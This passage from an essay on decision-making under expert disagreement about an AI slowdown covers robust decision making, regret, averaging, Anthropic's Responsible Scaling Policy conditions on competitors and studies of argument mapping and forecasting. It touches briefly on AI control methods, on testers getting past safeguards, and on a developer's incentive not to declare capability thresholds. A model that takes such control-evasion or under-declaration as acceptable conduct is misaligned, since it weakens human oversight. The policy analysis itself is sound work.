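Even an accurate signpost is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, therefore links signposts to warning times. Take the earlier example, in which the leaders are nine months ahead and lose three-quarters of a month every month. If they want to keep a three-month lead and need two months to restart training, they have to decide whether to restart by the time the lead is down to 4.5 months, which is halfway through the year.

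The assumptions behind B's plan need to be examined in the same way. Carrying on as usual assumes, for example, that nobody will deploy a dangerous model before control methods are ready. Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues used assumption-based planning this way in *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, to compare rival strategies instead of checking a single plan. They chose counterterrorism because emotion and deep uncertainty make it hard for experts and citizens to weigh the alternatives, as they do with AI.

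### A policy that does tolerably in every model

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed, starts from several models. Analysts run each policy through all the models, usually with many different inputs, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in every model, even if a different policy would do better in any given one.

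In a paper published in 2010, Lempert and David Groves applied this to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. Nobody knew how much climate change would affect the supply. The most promising policy they found was to expand a groundwater storage programme and recycle more water immediately, and to invest in efficiency and storm water capture later only if monitoring pointed to a shortage. This policy eliminated more than 80% of the very costly outcomes they had found for the existing plan. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) extends the approach to national security.

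The official can do a small version by hand. The table below gives the risk of catastrophe under three policies. The last two rows use the variant in which a careless rival ignores control methods even when adequate ones exist. In the last column, rivals join the slowdown, so the chance that a careless rival leads stays at 20%.

| Model | Carry on | Slow down whatever rivals do | Slow down with verified compliance |
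|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| B's | 12.4% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| A's, careless rival ignores the methods | 14.8% | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| B's, careless rival ignores the methods | 14.8% | 22.0% | 14.1% |

If rivals refuse, the developers carry on and face the risk in the first column. The conditional slowdown therefore doesn't increase the risk in any of the four models, whereas the unconditional one increases it in both versions of B's model. But if rivals can cheat without the inspections catching them, the developers could end up with the risks in the middle column.

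Neither expert will be entirely happy with the condition. It lowers B's estimate by almost exactly the one point that B wants in return for a year's delay, so B no longer objects to the slowdown but has little reason to support it. B still has doubts about safety research, which the official could address by proposing six months at first, with an extension only if the outside testers report progress. A would lose the whole benefit of a slowdown if rivals refused. If the delay counts as a one-point loss, A should prefer the conditional version only if rivals are at least 80% likely to comply.

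When no policy does well everywhere, analysts often compare regret. The regret of a policy $p$ in a model $m$ is how much worse it does than the best available policy in that model:

$$\text{regret}(p, m) = \text{loss}(p, m) - \min_{p'} \text{loss}(p', m).$$

Suppose the conditional version is impossible, and take A's and B's original models. Carrying on has a regret of 3.3 points if A is right, and slowing down has a regret of 1.7 points if B is right, so an official who wants to minimize her largest possible regret would slow down. But if the loss includes one point for the delay, the regrets become 2.3 and 2.7, and she would carry on. The rule is cautious, but she still has to decide how heavily to weigh a delay.

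It also gives a lot of power to whoever supplies the most extreme model. Anyone could block a policy by submitting a model in which the policy leads to disaster, so the official needs a standard for admitting models, such as a stated reason for every number. Even then, a policy that is robust across the models she has could still fail if none of them is right.

### When to average

The official could also average the two estimates. If she thinks that A's model is right with probability $w$ and B's is right otherwise, the laws of probability tell her to weight their estimates by $w$ and $1-w$. Slowing down is then worthwhile when

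$$3.3\,w - 1.7\,(1-w) > 1,$$

which means when $w$ is above about 55%. This is a sensible way to choose if she has to decide now, can't alter the policies and won't learn anything more.

Averaging is also defensible when experts estimate the same quantity from different evidence. Their errors partly cancel, and the squared error of the average is never greater than the average of their squared errors. But shared errors don't cancel, such as those from a forecast they all relied on.

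Averaging the two experts' estimates leaves out what she could gain by finding out who is right. With equal weights, a slowdown reduces the risk by only 0.8 points, so she would reject it and might consider the matter closed. If she could first learn which expert was right, she would slow down only in the half of cases where it was A, and gain 2.3 points in those cases after subtracting the harm from delay. Averaged over all cases, knowing who is right is worth 1.1 points, more than the assumed harm from the year's delay. No early test will be that conclusive, but the calculation shows why a trial period with a signpost can be better than a firm yes or no.

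### Anthropic's condition about competitors

Anthropic has written a belief about competitors into a condition for pausing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) summarised the original policy, without mentioning competitors, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

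Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the company's commitment to delay development and deployment depend on its competitors. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

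A separate commitment covers the opposite situation. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic would match their precautions and delay its own models until it can do so. Neither commitment covers a close rival with weak precautions, which is what B worries about.

Anthropic's main reason is also much like B's. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has not happened yet. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic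 had an incentive not to declare it.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to think the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic replied in the post's LessWrong comments that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, this could have been stated directly in the policy, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin also listed the loss of unilateral commitments among his complaints about Anthropic. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

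Another criticism is that the condition treats competitors' speed as something Anthropic only observes, when Anthropic's own speed may affect it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can pull others towards safer practices. If the acceleration is large, a company that keeps going because its rivals are close is partly responsible for how close they are.

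The commitment also requires clear evidence of a lead, so it does not bind Anthropic when nobody knows how close the rivals are. Someone who shared A's views might have written the reverse, a promise to delay unless there is clear evidence that a careless rival is about to catch up. That version would mention the same belief but require evidence for going ahead rather than for delaying. The policy also gives no test for "soon" or "significant", and Anthropic admits that it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

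Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the condition word for word. It adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a clarification first made in version 3.1 in April. But the meaning of "highly capable" has changed. In version 3.0, it meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 requires either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further. If AI greatly sped up progress but other factors kept the overall pace constant, the threshold would not be met.

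Soon afterwards, at the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The condition that would have forced a delay probably did not apply. According to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News), the company had said in a filing that none of its current models had crossed the threshold, and Amodei did not describe Anthropic as having a large lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead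 of Chinese models.

He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. His belief about competitors therefore seems to limit how long a delay he will accept, without ruling out delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. This resembles the official's trial period, although Anthropic itself will judge the progress.

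The written condition may change again. Anthropic said in the same filing that it was considering an update to the policy, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate framework on the pace of development.

### A decision record

Whatever the official decides, she should write down what the decision depends on while she still remembers. One page is enough. For a slowdown, it might begin like this:

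| Assumption | Who holds it | Confidence | Signpost | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown makes adequate control methods much more likely | A; B expects a small effect | A: from 50% to 70%. B: from 50% to 55% | Testers still get past the best methods easily | After six months |
| A less careful rival will not take the lead during the slowdown | A; B disagrees | A: 70%. B: 40% | An outside rival matches the leaders on the chosen tests | Every three months |
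| Adequate methods help even if a careless rival leads | Both | Neither has given a reason | A developer ignores control methods that are free to use | Before the slowdown starts |

She can use the names to see whom to call when a signpost appears. She should look into the third row first, because that shared assumption could reverse A's advice. She should also write down what she will do if each signpost appears, and have A and B agree to the wording. Otherwise, A could dismiss six months of poor test results as too early to count, and B could dismiss good results on the grounds that the tests were too easy.

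Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a similar record for safety goals, and preserves the original text of those the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The entry includes a deadline of 1 January 2027, the criteria for success, and a statement of "moderate confidence". Anthropic reported that it reached the goal on 6 October. Readers can check that claim against the original wording, but they can't tell whether "moderate" meant 50% or 80%, so a number would make the record more useful.

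## Whether stating assumptions improves judgement

The official's one-page record takes about an hour, while two complete models, with interviews, swap tests and outside critics, could take several people weeks. The extra work may help A and B understand each other better, change their minds or forecast more accurately, or it may help the official make a better decision. Researchers have to test these benefits separately, because A could learn to describe B's view perfectly and still reject it, or could move towards B and become less accurate if A was right to begin with.

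### Understanding the other side

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar in which first-year Princeton students drew argument maps of philosophy articles. The students practised finding unstated premises, which the maps mark with a dashed border. For one unit, they read the same texts and wrote on the same topics as students in a lecture course. A grader who did not know who had written each essay marked 15 seminar essays and 44 lecture-course essays. The seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding of the arguments and the lecture-course essays 5.8, a difference of about one standard deviation.

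The maps may not explain all of the improvement. The students had applied to join the seminar, got individual feedback every week and spent five and a half hours a week on the exercises. Cullen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of the teaching. The students also had no reason to misread the articles, unlike someone reading a rival they have argued with for years.

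The evidence from real opponents is mostly self-reported. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) draws on surveys or interviews of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with conflicting theories designed and ran a study together. The outcome they reported most often was a deeper understanding of the problem. One scholar said the two sides had been measuring their variables differently, and another said that having to justify choices showed which ones looked arbitrary to the other team. In the AI-risk collaboration, participants could mostly state their opponents' best arguments by the end, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the eight weeks of discussion had helped.

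### Changing one's mind

People overrate how well they understand everyday devices until they try to explain them. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether the same is true of policies, and whether discovering this makes people's opinions less extreme. In the first of three online experiments, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 people who had also rated their positions beforehand, the average distance of those positions from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3.

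In the second experiment, 47 people explained how a policy works and 65 listed reasons for a position on it. Only those who explained became more moderate. People can list reasons without knowing how a policy works, because a reason can appeal to a value or a rule. In the third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could donate to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained the policy.

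Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 and then 405 people, and the third with 343. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the best result. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed just as extreme. An interviewer therefore has less reason to expect B to become more moderate after answering "how would that happen?"

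*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports a study of 5,139 citizens of Hong Kong after the political conflict there, using more controversial policies. Positions were more extreme when people articulated their understanding. *I Know That I Know Nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo) tested the idea that exposing gaps in people's understanding would make them less prejudiced towards those who think differently. The first experiment, with 296 people, did not support it.

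Sloman and Vives (2022) found moderation again, but only on issues that people judge by their consequences, and not on issues involving protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. This difference might explain the result in Hong Kong. It explains Crawford and Ruscio's results less convincingly, since a close replication should use much the same policies as the original. Sloman also co-wrote the original study. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists only the two failures, so readers who rely on it will miss the partial success.

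The fall in self-rated understanding therefore looks fairly reliable, but the moderation of positions does not. Asking A to explain how a slowdown would help is a good way to find gaps in A's model, but a poor way to soften A's position. A softer position would not necessarily be more accurate anyway. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people believe something more strongly after justifying it, so an interviewer who keeps asking "why do you support this?" could make an expert harder to persuade.

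Isch and colleagues asked the scholars in their survey whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34% (10 people) described some updating, 24% (7) described none, and 41% (12) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough.

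These figures are probably too optimistic for AI strategy. Everyone who responded had completed or nearly completed a collaboration, and nobody had measured their beliefs beforehand. They also had new data to react to, but A and B can't run an experiment on a slowdown. In the AI-risk collaboration, where participants had only arguments and the news, views barely changed.

Hearing someone else's model can also change people's minds, at least if they are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or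 a similarly severe loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

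(One more person had heard nothing.) The groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so greater initial worry does not explain why the people who knew most did not change their estimates. They had probably heard the arguments before. A and B have read much the same papers, so they should expect to react more like the people in the bottom two rows.

The evidence has obvious weaknesses. The study had no control group, people answered immediately after a persuasive talk, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The fall among experts comes from two people. People reported their prior familiarity only after the event, so those impressed by the talk may have underestimated how much they had known. The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In the experiments on policies, by contrast, people who had to produce an explanation themselves thought they understood less.

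### Reasoning from given evidence

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded four teams to develop software to improve reasoning and planned an independent trial of all four systems. The trial ended early without useful data because so many of the volunteers, who were paid very little, dropped out. One team had expected this and tested its own system, BARD, separately.

*BARD* (2020) describes software that a small group uses to build a Bayesian network. The group follows a version of the Delphi method for each step, such as choosing the factors or drawing the arrows. The software also drafts an explanation of the finished network.

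In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to work in 25 teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. They recruited mainly through social media and student organisations at an Australian university. Participants spent five weeks on three problems with correct answers. "Kernel error" tests whether people see that confirming one explanation makes another less likely. For example, if a model's weights leak and an employee admits to posting them, a hack becomes less likely. "Cyberattack" tests whether people notice that two pieces of evidence can share the same source of error.

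| Problem | Individuals' average | BARD teams' average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

Korb and colleagues put the advantage at between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. But the trial compared individuals with teams of about five active members, and each team submitted one report, which could have been the best one that any member had written. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five people working alone will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. So a large part of the advantage could come from having five attempts. Also, about half the participants in each condition dropped out.

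Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, ran a fairer comparison, in which all 59 participants worked alone. Those who used a version of BARD earned 48% of the available marks, against 32% for those given only general advice on reasoning and a blank document. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations, and larger (48% against 20%) on the questions stated explicitly in the problems. Cruz and colleagues assigned people to groups by the dates they had signed up for, and gave the BARD group 3.5 hours of training instead of 1.5, so some of the difference may be due to training.

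Together, these trials make it quite likely that building a network helps people work out what follows from a set of probabilities. Korb and colleagues compare it to using a calculator. However, the test problems supplied the probabilities. Nobody can tell A and B whether a year of research would raise the chance of adequate control methods to 55% or to 70%, and they can't get that figure from software either.

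Argument maps contain no probabilities, but they may still improve reasoning. Cullen and colleagues gave 105 seminar students and 56 others a section of the American law school admission test at the beginning and end of the semester. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time and the others 0.5 more, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations, but the doubts about the teaching apply here too. Korb and colleagues cite a review which found that a semester of argument mapping improved critical thinking by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did.

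Some explicit methods do not improve judgement. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which several intelligence agencies recommend, an analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned ACH with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The ACH group's probabilities were marginally less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning they broke the laws of probability more, for example by not adding up to 100%.

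Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked at how the 50 analysts in this experiment had used the information. Those using ACH were less likely to take account of base rates, which say how common each possibility is to begin with. Suppose that criminals commit 95% of thefts of AI models and foreign governments commit 5%. A clue at one company is twice as likely if a government was responsible. In an ACH table, the clue would count against criminals and favour a government. But the probability that a government did it is only

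$$\frac{0.05 \times 2}{0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

As Dhami and colleagues acknowledge, their task had very unequal base rates, the condition in which ACH should do worst. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) adds that earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate, and real analysts rarely have such evidence. But Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, even though that is its main purpose.

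An ACH table and a Bayesian network both show how somebody reasoned, but the table, unlike the network, may combine the evidence incorrectly. Writing assumptions down seems to help only if the method then uses them properly, though it does at least let other people correct the result. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which adjusting people's probabilities afterwards to obey the laws of probability made them more accurate.

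### Splitting a forecast into parts

None of these trials scored forecasts against real events. There is better evidence that exchanging reasons in a group helps. According to research that Korb and colleagues cite, Delphi groups have generally made better short-term forecasts than groups that talk freely or the average of members' first answers. But forecasts about AI catastrophes are rarely short-term, and most people who build a model also split the question into parts.

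Splitting an estimate into parts can make it more or less accurate, depending on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise, it often made the estimates worse.

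Suppose someone's direct guess at the number of advanced chips in a country is typically wrong by a factor of 10, but they can estimate each of four components to within a factor of 2. If the four errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of $2^{\sqrt{4}} = 4$, which is better than the direct guess. But if they could have guessed the total to within a factor of 3, splitting it into components would have made the estimate worse. And if all four errors go in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 16.

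It isn't clear which result applies to a chain like Carlsmith's. The experts are very uncertain, but they are estimating a probability rather than an enormous quantity. Nobody can look up this probability, unlike the facts that MacGregor and Armstrong's participants estimated.

Splitting can also make people forget what is not listed. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also gave the missing causes too little weight. The graph for A and B shows two routes to catastrophe, and both experts may be underestimating the routes it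 omits.

### Expertise lost in words

Asking experts to explain themselves may make their judgement worse. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and the surgeons whose teaching left out half of what they did are an example. An expert who then relies on the part she can state may do worse than if nobody had asked, because she gives too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words and too little to impressions built up over years.

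In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' rankings. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. In a task closer to strategy, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) found that self-described basketball experts predicted the results of real games less accurately if they analysed their reasons first.

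An AI strategist may have similar knowledge. Someone who has negotiated with technology companies for 20 years may sense that an agreement to slow down would collapse, but be unable to explain why she thinks so. A causal map would omit her impression or replace it with a plausible reason she invented for the interviewer.

But there is little reason to trust such impressions about a slowdown. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposing views of intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it is reliable only when a field is regular enough to learn from and people get good feedback. Basketball fans see hundreds of results a year, whereas no one has seen a year-long slowdown. The negotiator has often seen whether companies keep agreements, so her impression may be worth something on that question, but not on whether the extra year would prevent a catastrophe.

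Public decisions also need reasons that others can check. A slowdown would cost companies money and might delay medicines, and the people affected can't tell whether an expert's hunch comes from experience or from the interests of the expert's employer. This would be a good reason to ask for an explicit model even if it were slightly less accurate than the expert's intuition.

An official can consider both the expert's direct estimate and the model's result, as long as the interviewer recorded the estimate before asking for any reasons. Researchers could find out which is usually more accurate by comparing them across many forecasts with known outcomes.

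### Deciding better

A decision can be good even if it turns out badly, so researchers usually check whether it fits the person's information and values. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Dawn Stacey and colleagues, 2024) reviews 209 trials of leaflets, videos and websites that set out a patient's options and their likely effects, and help patients work out what matters to them. Patients who used these aids knew more and were more likely to choose an option that fitted their values. But the probabilities in a decision aid usually come from studies of earlier patients, and A and B have no earlier slowdowns to study.

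The official's decision record is closer to a checklist. Korb and colleagues note that checklists have greatly reduced errors in flying and surgery, where the lists contain things people are known to forget, but nobody has enough experience with AI agreements to write an equally reliable list.

No participants in this section's experiments had to make a decision about AI governance. The Harvard survey and the AI-risk collaboration were about AI, but they measured beliefs, not decisions. The ACH trial involved working analysts, but most of the other experiments used students, members of the public or people recruited online. Their tasks involved puzzles, exam questions and familiar policies, all of which either had a correct answer or had long been debated in public.

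A trial on an AI decision would be feasible. Researchers could give one group of policy staff two essays, by A and B, and give another group the same essays along with the two models. Each participant would recommend for or against the slowdown. The researchers would then tell everyone that careless developers ignore control methods even when good ones exist. On A's numbers, the slowdown would no longer be worth a year's delay, so participants who had relied on A's argument should change their advice. The trial would show whether the models help them notice this.
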